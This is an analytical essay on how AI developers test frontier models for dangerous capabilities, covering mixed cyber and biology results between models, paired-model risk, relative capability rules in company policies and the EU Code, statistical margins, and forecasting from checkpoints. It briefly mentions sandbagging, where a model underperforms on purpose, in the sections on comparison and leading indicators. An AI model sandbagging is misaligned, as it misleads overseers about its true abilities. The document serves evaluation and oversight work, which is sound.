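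Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity, yet the model produced working attacks in 131 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. General progress evidently carried over into a dangerous domain. But Mythos 5, whose general ability is about the same as Opus 5's, succeeded 221 times, so models with similar general ability can still differ widely in a dangerous one.

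### Mixed results between models of one developer

The Opus 5 card is the most detailed public comparison of two models of similar general ability from one developer. The two score almost the same on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which is calculated from internal results, but they differ greatly in some other respects.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
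| Firefox: working attacks in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage cyber operations: challenges completed | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| Open-source software: targets with at least some success | 79.4% | 80% |
| Speeding up low-level code: best result | 449x | 431x |
| Forecasting: error (lower is better) | 5.68 | 4.51 |

The general index ranks Opus 5 first, but its lead is well within the margin of error. A developer that used the index to choose which model to test for cyber risk would have picked the one with weaker cyber capabilities. Anthropic tested both and found that Opus 5 was almost as good as the other model at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them.

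In AI research, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each lead on three of the six tasks that Anthropic reports. The most instructive task is forecasting, where Anthropic treats an error below 5.3 as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Mythos 5 met that threshold, as did the older Opus 4.7 with an error of 4.78, but Opus 5 did not.

That is unusual within a single line of models. Opus 5, for example, beat Opus 4.8, its immediate predecessor, on all 17 benchmarks in the card's summary of general capabilities. Mixed results are more common between lines. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Opus 5 beat the pair on 9 of the 14 benchmarks for which the summary has scores for both. Four of its five losses were by less than one point, which could easily be chance.

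Safeguards can also make test results misleading. In Anthropic's own runs of FrontierBench, a set of difficult science and engineering tasks, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.7%. But Fable 5's safety filters flagged 42% of requests, and Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 scores only 18.7% by itself, so Fable 5's result is partly that of a much weaker model. To find the strongest model in a domain, a developer has to compare models with their safeguards off.

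Biology was the hardest domain to judge. On short, well-defined tasks, Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead. For example, it had the higher median score at designing RNA sequences and at predicting how well they would work. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology, largely because of this kind of evidence.

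This seems right for a threat that involves long, open-ended research, but the evidence is thin. It comes from three runs and used an unfinished version of Opus 5. Anthropic also relied on this judgement when it decided to run only automated biology tests on Opus 5, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. If a developer ranks two models wrongly, it may leave out the most informative tests on the model that needs them most.

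The ranking of two models can change even on a single test. On the virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, according to the company's September card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does not regard the changes as meaningful differences in ability.

On another of the UK institute's ranges, which has 23 steps, Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than any other model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The best attempt is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve with many tries, and the average is better if the attacker has only one.

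Stein-Perlman asks for tests of every model that *might* be the most powerful. To do this, a developer can run cheap tests on all its models, then test further any that score close to the top. The less stable the test, the wider that margin should be. On the virology questions, updating the test moved the gap between the two models by 0.07, so a lead of 0.03 should not have ruled either out.

The same principle applies to different versions of one model. For the biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots of Opus 5, along with a version without its usual refusals, and reported the highest score on each test. This tends to overstate ability slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one, but overstating ability is safer than understating it.

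A new flagship model can simplify the choice. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, and that it matches or exceeds Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore concentrate its cyber testing on one model. The biology results were less clear. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated virology questions, just below Mythos 5, and biology experts who had worked with both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5. Anthropic reports modest gains in biology overall, but each model might still be the strongest on some biological tasks.

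### When somebody can use both models

The highest score in each domain can still be too low if one person can use two models. Suppose a task has two stages, and success requires both. The first model succeeds at the first stage 80% of the time and at the second 30% of the time. For the second model, the figures are the other way round. If the stages are independent, the chances of completing the task are:

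- first model alone: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- second model alone: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- the better model at each stage: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

With the alarm at 0.5, neither model would trigger it, because the highest score in the domain would be 0.24. But a user with access to both models would score well above it. The pair's relative advantage grows as tasks get longer. With two stages, the pair succeeds about 2.7 times as often as either model alone. With four stages and alternating strengths, each model alone completes about 6% of attempts and the pair completes 41%, about seven times as many.

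The pair has an advantage even if the stages are not independent. Some versions of a task may be harder at both stages, so a model that succeeds at one stage is more likely to succeed at the other. However strong this effect is, these success rates give a single model between 0.1 and 0.3 and the pair between 0.6 and 0.8. It matters more whether one model can easily continue the other's work. If some handovers fail, the pair's 0.64 falls in proportion, and the pair loses its advantage when fewer than 37.5% of handovers succeed.

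Retries also reduce the benefit of a second model. If a failed attempt at a stage is obvious and uses few resources, a single model with five attempts at each stage completes the task about 83% of the time. A second model helps most when attempts use many resources, or when a mistake at one stage goes unnoticed until the end.

The Frontier Model Forum recognises this gap in current testing. Tests for a particular obstacle to an attack usually examine one model at a time, so they may miss the risk from models with complementary strengths. The Forum's example is one model that is good at generating ideas but weak on the details of carrying them out, and another with the opposite strengths. It does not estimate how often this happens.

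Testing every pair would soon become a lot of work, since five models form 10 pairs and ten models form 45. If a developer records a score for each stage as well as for the whole task, it can get a first estimate without any joint tests by multiplying together the highest score from each stage. If the estimate is well below the alarm, a joint test is unlikely to be worth running. If one model is already above the alarm alone, the developer needs stronger safeguards anyway, and testing the pair adds little unless a higher threshold is near. A joint test is most useful when each model is below the alarm but the estimate for the pair is above it.

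The models must also have different strengths. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Opus 5 at finding vulnerabilities and much better at exploiting them, so adding Opus 5 would help little, judging by those results. Epoch's second pattern has Claude models at one end and OpenAI models at the other, which suggests that complementary models may more often come from different companies. A developer could include a rival's public model in its joint tests, but it would usually have to leave the rival's safeguards on, so it might underestimate what the pair can do.

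Anthropic already runs one harmless test that combines the work of two models. In a variant of the RNA design task, each model receives eight graded reports by Mythos Preview and is asked to improve on them. The variant is meant to measure how well a model learns from earlier attempts, and it also gives the models more time, so the results do not show how much of any improvement comes from combining models. Still, it shows that a joint test can be fairly simple.

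Any such test should be based on the abilities a user can actually reach. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it allowed everyone to use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, a use that Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 was slightly better at finding vulnerabilities, but only vetted users had access to it, so Opus 5 was the model to test for this use by the general public. This example follows the second half of Stein-Perlman's rule, which also applies to pairs. A developer should combine only the abilities that the same person can obtain, but should take into account that people can get around some safeguards.

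Withdrawing the older model is another way to deal with both problems. In the invented example, it would lower the highest biology score from 58 to 45, and nobody could combine the two models through the developer's service. The highest cyber score would still be 57, because that is the new model's score.

Withdrawal works only if the developer controls every copy of the model, so it fails if the weights have been published or stolen. If staff keep using the old model, the risk from internal use remains. If a competitor offers a model that is just as good at biology, outsiders lose little from the withdrawal. Legitimate researchers, however, may lose the developer's best tool for their work. Restricting dangerous biology requests on the older model would disrupt their work less, provided the restrictions hold up against people who try to get round them.

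## 2025: comparing a new model with one already assessed

Most new models are not their developer's most capable in any dangerous area, and fully testing all of them would take time away from testing the ones that are the most capable. Developers therefore compare a new model with a reference model, an earlier model they have already assessed. If the new model is no more capable, they rely on their conclusion about the earlier one. In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment.

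The comparison can support either of two arguments. A developer may argue that the new model is less capable than a model judged safe without safeguards, so it does not matter how well the new model's safeguards work. Or the developer may argue that the new model is about as capable as one that is safe only because of its safeguards, and that the new model will have the same safeguards.

The argument from shared safeguards needs more evidence, because the developer also has to show that the safeguards work just as well on the new model. Separate software that screens conversations can protect both models, but refusals trained into the old model do not carry over, so the developer has to train the new model to refuse and check that it does.

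According to the Forum, a comparison is usually enough for a model behind the frontier. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests whether the model removes specific obstacles to an attack. If no obstacle remains, the developer simulates the attack. Anthropic took a similar shortcut when it judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology than the newer Opus 5 and ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5.

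### What the comparison measures

The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader ability, such as tests of mathematics, science and general problem-solving. A developer can then infer something about a dangerous domain without testing it exhaustively. The Forum also gives examples of benchmarks that measure skills more directly related to the danger. LAB-Bench tests practical tasks from biology research, WMDP tests knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack, and SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software problems, as a guide to their autonomy. A developer may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the results come close to a worrying level.

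General ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, as the Firefox results of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The Forum suggests that experts look for models that perform similarly on general tests but have improved in a narrow area relevant to a threat.

Both models also have to be tested under the same conditions. The Forum advises prompting them in the same way, repeating the runs with varied wording, and comparing models at similar stages of development. Developers should also find out whether a low score comes from refusals or from "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose. Unfinished models and models that refuse or sandbag look weaker than they are, so in a relative assessment they may not be tested further. The same can happen to a new model if the questions leaked into the reference model's training data, because the reference score will then be too high.

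Developers run and score the same benchmark in different ways, so a company can't reliably compare its result with a competitor's published figure. The company also needs tests hard enough to separate the models. If the reference model scores 98% and the new one 99%, the gap is only one point, although the new model makes half as many mistakes.

### Where the comparison fails

How much a gain matters depends on how close the reference model is to a threshold. If it scored 20 and the alarm is at 60, a gain of three points is unimportant, and even a large measurement error would not bring the new model near the alarm. If it scored 58, the same gain triggers the alarm. The Forum accepts modest gains without deeper tests when the reference model is far from the threshold. It warns against relying on benchmarks when the model is close, because a small improvement in score could be real progress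 towards a dangerous ability.

Requiring a fuller assessment after a fixed amount of growth or time, as the early policies did, guards against jumps in ability that benchmarks miss, because the assessment happens even when a model seems far from the threshold. The Forum adds that developers may prefer to do further tests on too many models, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

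The comparison also fails when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as using a computer or reasoning at length before it answers. Suppose a new model can watch a video of a laboratory experiment and point out mistakes. Written biology questions would not reveal this ability, and the model might score lower on them than its predecessor while being more useful to someone growing a pathogen. In such cases, the Forum wants experts to work out which obstacles the new ability might remove. It thinks a new ability that could help with laboratory work may justify thorough tests even if the model is behind the frontier on general benchmarks. Basic computer use or a longer memory for text may need no extra tests if an attacker could achieve as much by existing methods.

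Any error in the original assessment carries over to each model that the developer clears by comparison. If the testers underestimated the reference model, they have probably underestimated the others too. The same is true if users later find better ways to prompt the reference model. The Forum suggests treating some test results as valid only for a limited time, because elicitation often improves quickly after a release. Every verdict that depends on the reference model's result should expire when that result does.

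Small gains can also add up. Suppose the alarm is at 60, the reference model scored 50, and the developer ignores gains of up to three points. If it compares each new model with the one just before it, four releases could bring the score to 62 without a full test. Comparing each model with the last fully tested one prevents this.

### How the rules define "more capable"

Several company policies and the EU's code of practice use versions of this shortcut. They differ in what they compare a model with and in what the developer can skip if the model passes.

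Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lighter tests do not replace the full risk assessment before release, but the developer need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

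The main effect of a successful comparison is that the developer faces less outside scrutiny. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that independent evaluators must assess a model unless the developer has already shown it to be comparably safe, or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer also does not have to publish summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

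The reference model must already comply with the Code, according to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer compares the two models for one risk at a time. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from a negligible error, and the developer must know of no other difference between the models that would raise the risk.

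A model that is weaker in biology and stronger in cyber could therefore pass for biology and fail for cyber. Within a single risk, a clear gain on one relevant benchmark is enough for the model to fail, regardless of its average score. The developer still has to judge which benchmarks are relevant and how small an error is negligible. But signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk, so a developer would find it hard to defend choosing benchmarks that hid a gain.

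Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to 15 April 2025. OpenAI evaluates a new flagship model even if its comparison with an earlier model gives mixed results. The comparison matters for incremental updates, where the criterion is an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

This wording compares the update with OpenAI's expectations as well as with the earlier model. Taken literally, it would exclude a large gain that the company had predicted, though it would be odd to call an update with such a gain incremental. The wording doesn't specify whether a jump in one domain is enough if the model gets worse in others, but the safer reading is that it is enough.

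Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) clarifies that the 4x and six-month thresholds in its October 2024 policy are measured from the last fully assessed model, so small gains cannot add up unnoticed. If three successive models after that one each have 1.8 times the effective compute of the model before, the third has 5.8 times that of the last fully assessed model and needs a full test.

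The clause works less well for mixed results. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Suppose coding and science are weighted equally on a logarithmic scale. If a new model improved in science as much as it would with ten times the computation, but didn't improve in coding, it would count as only a 3.2x increase in effective compute and need no further testing until the six months were up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order a full assessment, but would have to notice the gain first.

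The same policy allowed an almost fourfold increase in effective compute over a model judged safe, but no increase over one judged dangerous. If a model required stronger security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause training of any other model with "comparable or greater" capabilities, defined as 1x or more in effective compute. This fits the Forum's advice that comparisons need more care near a threshold.

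Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) commits the company to publishing a discussion of each new public model that is "significantly more capable than any of the models covered" in its latest Risk Report, a regular report on its models' risks. The word "any" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the new model must surpass every covered model. It could also mean that surpassing one is enough, in which case almost every new release would qualify, because the reports cover all public models, including weak ones.

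Anthropic revised this part of the policy in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than "all models" whose risks it has publicly analysed. That settles the meaning of "any" in the earlier wording. It also narrows the duty, because analyses in system cards and other public documents now count as well as those in Risk Reports. A model similar to one already covered in a system card no longer needs a separate analysis, which avoids repetition. But if Anthropic compares each release with the model in the last system card, a series of modest gains could go without a separate analysis until the next Risk Report.

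This clause is harder to apply to mixed results. A new model might surpass all earlier ones in automated research but trail one of them in biology. If "capable" refers to overall ability, whether the new model counts as more capable depends on how much weight each domain gets. If it refers to ability in any one domain, Anthropic has to publish. The policy lets the company decide which reading applies. The policy's rule for internal models suits mixed results better, because it depends on whether a model could pose *risks* from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those already analysed, regardless of any weakness in biology.

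Anthropic has also used one fixed reference model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A fixed reference prevents gradual drift, but almost every frontier model will eventually surpass it, and the comparison will then no longer save work.

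| Rule | What the new model is compared with | What the developer avoids if it passes | Effect of a mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | A model that already complies | Outside evaluation and published summaries | Fails for each risk in which it is clearly stronger |
| OpenAI (2025) | The earlier version and what OpenAI expected | A new evaluation of an incremental update | Unclear if only one domain improves |
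| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | The last fully assessed model | A full assessment | Gains and losses may cancel out |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (2026) | Models in the latest Risk Report | A separate published analysis | Depends on "any" and "capable" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | All models with a public risk analysis | A separate published analysis | Depends on "capable" |

### Showing that a model is not stronger

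All these rules need a way to tell a real gain from chance. The usual statistical test checks for convincing evidence of a gain. This is the wrong test for clearing a model, because the less a developer tests, the less likely it is to find such evidence. With 20 tasks, a new model could succeed at three more than the reference model, a gain of 15 percentage points, and the result would not be statistically significant.

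The developer should instead have to show that any gain is smaller than a margin set in advance. If the margin is three points, the new model passes only when the evidence rules out a gain of more than three. Testing on too few tasks then makes it harder to clear the model.

The two models should attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are hard for both, and comparing the models task by task removes much of this shared variation. Suppose that on 200 tasks the new model scores 52% and the reference model 50%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The numbers of tasks would be:

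| | Reference model succeeds | Reference model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New model succeeds** | 77 | 27 |
| **New model fails** | 23 | 73 |

Only the 50 tasks on which the models differ tell the developer which is stronger, and the new model wins those by just 27 to 23. The standard error measures how much the two-point gap would typically vary if the developer drew a fresh set of tasks. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, correlation *ρ* and *n* tasks, it is:

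√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))] / *n*}

This comes to about 3.5 points, compared with 5.0 if the models had attempted separate sets of tasks. To find the largest plausible gain, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed gap, which gives 2 + 5.8 = 7.8 points. (Using 1.645 gives a 5% risk of clearing a model whose true gain equals the margin.) A gain of more than three points is therefore quite plausible, and the model fails the test, although nobody has shown that it is stronger.

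The next table gives the number of tasks a developer would need for an 80% chance of clearing the new model, assuming success rates near 50% and the same correlation.

| Margin | If the models are equally capable | If the new model is 2 points better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,720 tasks | 15,500 tasks |
| 5 points | 620 tasks | 1,720 tasks |
| 10 points | 155 tasks | 240 tasks |

Many dangerous-capability tests are far smaller than this. Anthropic's DNA-screening test, for example, covers ten pathogens. A comparison on a test of that size can reveal a large gain, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The developer can accept a wide margin if the reference model is far below the alarm. If the reference model is close to the alarm, the developer needs a narrower margin, and a full assessment may well be less work than writing the thousands of new tasks needed to get one.

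Running each task several times helps, but only up to a point. If half of the variation comes from luck in individual runs, five runs per task reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.7. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 2.5, because the 200 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might try.

The developer should choose the margin before it sees the scores. Otherwise it could see that the upper limit is 7.8 points and then set the margin at eight. The margin should also be smaller than the distance from the reference model's score to the alarm, with room left for weak elicitation. The right margin depends on how much additional danger a few points represent, so statistics cannot determine it.

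### False gains across many benchmarks

Comparing models on many benchmarks also makes false gains more likely. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on 20 independent benchmarks, using a test that wrongly shows a gain 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the rule were instead that no score could be even slightly higher, an equally capable model would pass only about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), ignoring ties. This is why the EU Code's allowance for error matters so much. In practice benchmarks overlap, so both problems are less severe than these figures imply.

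Statisticians often deal with this by requiring stronger evidence on each benchmark. If the chance of a false gain on each one is only 0.25%, the chance of at least one across all 20 falls to about 5%. But this is a poor choice when missing a real gain is the more serious mistake, because it makes real gains harder to detect. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the new model's lead must reach 9.9 points to count, up from 5.8, and the developer's chance of noticing a real eight-point gain on one benchmark falls from 73% to 29%.

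It is better to repeat the test on fresh tasks wherever a gain appears. A false gain has a 5% chance of appearing again, so the chance that any of the 20 benchmarks shows one twice is again about 5%. The real gain of eight points would appear both times in 54% of cases, nearly twice as often as with the stricter test. If a gain disappears the second time, the new model may still be stronger. To rule that out, the developer needs to combine the results and apply the margin.

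The margin test needs no correction for the number of benchmarks if the model must pass on every one. A model whose true gain exceeds the margin on any benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that benchmark, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But adding benchmarks also makes it harder for models that are no stronger to pass. An equally capable model with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent benchmarks will pass all of them only about 1% of the time. A few large, relevant benchmarks in each domain are therefore more useful than many small ones.

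### A procedure for mixed results

The following procedure combines the Forum's advice, the rules above and these calculations. It is not the policy of any company or regulator.

1. **Choose the comparison in advance.** For each domain, pick the strongest model that has undergone a full assessment, even if it is not the newest. Choose the benchmarks and set the margin, with a narrower one where the reference model is close to an alarm.
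2. **Test both models again.** Use the same tasks, tools, prompts and number of attempts, with refusals removed as far as possible. Do not rely on the reference model's old score if elicitation has improved since.
3. **Sort the results by domain.** The new model is "not stronger" if the evidence rules out a gain larger than the margin on every relevant benchmark. It is "stronger" if there is convincing evidence of such a gain. Anything else is unclear. Do not average across domains.
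4. **Repeat the close comparisons.** Use fresh tasks and combine the results of both rounds. If a domain is still unclear, treat the new model as stronger there.
5. **Look for new kinds of ability.** Ask experts whether a new tool, a new type of input or longer reasoning removes an obstacle that the benchmarks do not cover. If it does, treat every affected domain as one in which the model is stronger.
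6. **Reuse old evidence only where the new model is not stronger.** The original assessment must also still be valid, and it must cover the people who will have access to the new model and the tools they will have.
7. **Test the remaining domains in full.** The developer should not count weakness in one domain as a reason to do less in another.
8. **Recheck the safeguards.** In any domain where the reference model was safe only because of its safeguards, test whether they work on the new model, even if it is slightly weaker.
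9. **Keep the old reference model where the new one has not had a full test.** A model that passed only by comparison should not become the standard for the next.

In the invented two-model example, the developer could probably reuse the deployed model's assessment for biology, where the new model is 13 points behind, but would have to run full tests in cyber and AI research. The procedure saves more work when the models differ clearly in more domains, because fewer tests need repeating. If the models are closely matched in most domains, the developer may save time by skipping the comparison and testing the new model in full.

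## 2024 to 2026: measuring a model before its training ends

Comparisons with a reference model work best when both models are at similar stages of development. A developer that wants to know how dangerous its half-trained model would be if stolen has to test a checkpoint, which does not yet behave like a finished model.

After the first stage of training, a checkpoint may score low on a test because it cannot yet follow instructions, finish an answer or use tools, even if it has the knowledge the task requires. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied a small mathematics model that often failed to give its final answer in the required form. Reinforcement learning corrected this, so part of the apparent gain in mathematics came from better formatting.

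The format of the test also affects the score. *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI's account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, compares checkpoints on a programming benchmark in several formats. The format that gave the highest score changed during training, so the developers used the best result at each checkpoint.

### From prediction error to brief fine-tuning

The cheapest measure is how well a model predicts specialist text, such as virology papers. Developers usually express this as perplexity:

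perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ]

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the *i*-th of *N* tokens (words or word fragments). A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure perplexity before ordinary benchmarks become useful, and follow it continuously. But a model's perplexity on virology papers might fall because it has learned their vocabulary and style, even if it hasn't learned how to troubleshoot a failed experiment.

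Quick benchmarks are closer to the abilities that matter, but small ones are unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives a 95% margin of error of ±9.8 points for a 100-question test when the model gets about half the questions right, and ±4.4 points for 500 questions. It advises against using fewer than 500 questions to choose between checkpoints. If one checkpoint is really five points better than another, and their results on the same 100 questions have a correlation of 0.5, the better one will still score lower about 16% of the time. With 500 questions, this falls to about 1%.

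The Forum calls perplexity and quick benchmarks "leading indicators" when developers use them to decide which models need fuller tests. It says that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world ability from a benchmark gain, but that a large departure from the pattern of earlier models is still informative. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Some developers have begun building real-time dashboards of these indicators. Companies with many research groups may exempt training runs that use little computation, unless the model is trained on specialised data such as biological sequences.

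On hard tasks, all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, so developers can give partial credit for each step. If a task has ten independent steps and the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. With a 70% chance at each step, the completion rate is 2.8%, and with a 90% chance it is 35%. A test that counts only complete solutions would show almost no progress until late in training, while the score for individual steps would rise steadily from 50% to 90%. Partial credit can mislead if the designers chose the wrong steps, since a model may reach the goal by a route they did not think of.

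Repeated attempts can also uncover a rare ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, on a reasoning task called BoxNet. It solved 3.8% of problems with one attempt at each and 34% with 1,024. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 9.9% with one attempt and 51% with 1,024, so a base model's score over many attempts is not a safe upper limit on its ability after further training.

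Brief fine-tuning takes more compute, but it directly addresses a checkpoint's inability to take tests. SII and Xinxu AI fine-tuned copies of 23 checkpoints on 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following examples, going through the data twice for earlier checkpoints and once for later ones. This took about 228 billion tokens in total, or 2% of the 11.8 trillion in the main training run. The table gives four of the results, with ranks among the 13 earlier or 10 later checkpoints.

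| Training step | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 159,000 | 61.41 (1st of 13) | 66.22 (3rd) |
| 210,000 | 60.76 (6th of 13) | 66.83 (1st) |
| 270,000 | 65.26 (1st of 10) | 71.86 (6th) |
| 345,000 | 65.21 (3rd of 10) | 72.93 (1st) |

The two columns use different benchmarks, so only the ranks and the direction of change are comparable. Between steps 159,000 and 210,000, the score before fine-tuning fell while the score after fine-tuning rose. A developer who saw only the first column would have thought the model had stopped improving. In a tiered system, the quick test might never have triggered the full one.

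The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.80 for the earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the later ones. The lower figure may partly reflect noise, because the later checkpoints' scores before fine-tuning were all within 1.2 points of each other. The developers also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between neighbours may be chance. Scores after fine-tuning rose from 70.54 to 72.93 over the last part of training, while scores before fine-tuning stayed nearly flat, and that rise is harder to dismiss as chance.

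How quickly a model learns from fine-tuning also matters. *No Second Run* reports that for most models the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data:

*s*(*N*) = *b* + *k* log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

The score at the first measurement, after *N*₀ units of data, is *b*, and each tenfold increase in data adds *k* points. Suppose a score of 60 triggers the alarm. A checkpoint that starts at 50 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase needs 100 times the initial data to reach 60. A checkpoint that starts at 45 and gains 15 points needs only 10 times as much, so the lower-scoring checkpoint is more dangerous if a thief can fine-tune it. Anthropic's first policy accounted for this by also counting abilities that cheap post-training could bring out.

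A developer can fine-tune a copy of a checkpoint and run full dangerous-capability evaluations on it, but the evaluations take so long that the developer could test only a few checkpoints per training run.

### Forecasting the finished model

These tests measure a checkpoint as it is now, perhaps with a little extra training. To estimate the finished model's score, a developer can fit a curve to the scores of smaller or earlier models. A common choice is:

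log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* log *C*

Here *p* is the success rate, *C* is effective compute, and the developer estimates *a* and *b* from past results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%.

Suppose a model with one unit of effective compute succeeds at 10% of hacking tasks, and its successor with four units succeeds at 20%. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Another fourfold increase in compute, to 16 units, would raise the odds to 9/16, a success rate of 36%. If the alarm is set at 50%, the developer might decide to train to 16 units.

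But if the 20% came from a test of 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. The forecast would then range from 14% to 58%, even if the first model's score were exactly right. The developer needs more models, larger tests, or a shorter step before the next full test.

Few developers have many comparable models of their own, and computation is a poor guide across companies because some use it more efficiently than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced computation with a few general ability factors, which they calculated from ordinary benchmarks:

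log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃

They interpret *S*₁ as general ability, *S*₂ as reasoning and *S*₃ as programming. Within one family of models, each factor rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation. A developer can therefore estimate the factors at a checkpoint, project them to the end of training, and put the results into the equation.

For example, suppose the right side of the equation for a hacking test is −4 + 0.5*S*₁ + *S*₃. A checkpoint with *S*₁ = 4 and *S*₃ = 0.5 would succeed 18% of the time. That rate would rise to 50% if the rest of training raised both factors by one, but only to 27% if it raised general ability (*S*₁) alone by one. A forecast based on one general index would miss this difference.

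Ruan and colleagues calculated the factors from 77 models in 21 families. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the first factor explained only about half of the variation, but that analysis covered a wider range of benchmarks and had many more missing scores. The number of factors a forecast needs may therefore depend on which tests the developer includes.

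To test their method, Ruan and colleagues typically fitted the equation to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. On tasks where other researchers had described abilities as appearing suddenly, predictions based on the ability factors had a much lower mean squared error than those based on training computation. In May 2024 they also published forecasts for future models, which held up for models released by that September, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

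They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using only the results of much weaker models. This is encouraging, but they tested the predictions on only GPT-4 for one benchmark and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the other. The tasks were also harmless, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. Forecasting how well a model could help with biological weapons would require earlier models' results on tests of that ability, and a developer may have too few results to fit three factors.

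METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, requires such forecasts. The developer would estimate how much training computation its models would need to cross each threshold. Before training a leading model further, it would need an outside organisation to approve its argument that the next round would not cross a threshold for which it lacked safeguards. The developer would still run full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months, which would limit how long a wrong forecast could go uncorrected.

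### Predicting the effect of reinforcement learning

Curves fitted to the first stage of training may miss much of what comes later, because reinforcement learning now produces many of a model's most useful abilities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out whether its results are predictable. They fitted this curve:

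*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*]

The success rate rises from *R*₀ toward a ceiling *A*. It is halfway there when computation reaches *M*, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *R*₀ is 20%, *A* is 60%, *M* is 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1, the model reaches 28% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 90,000. A test at 2,500 GPU-hours would reveal only a fifth of the possible gain.

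In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model also stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three separate runs of the same method gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

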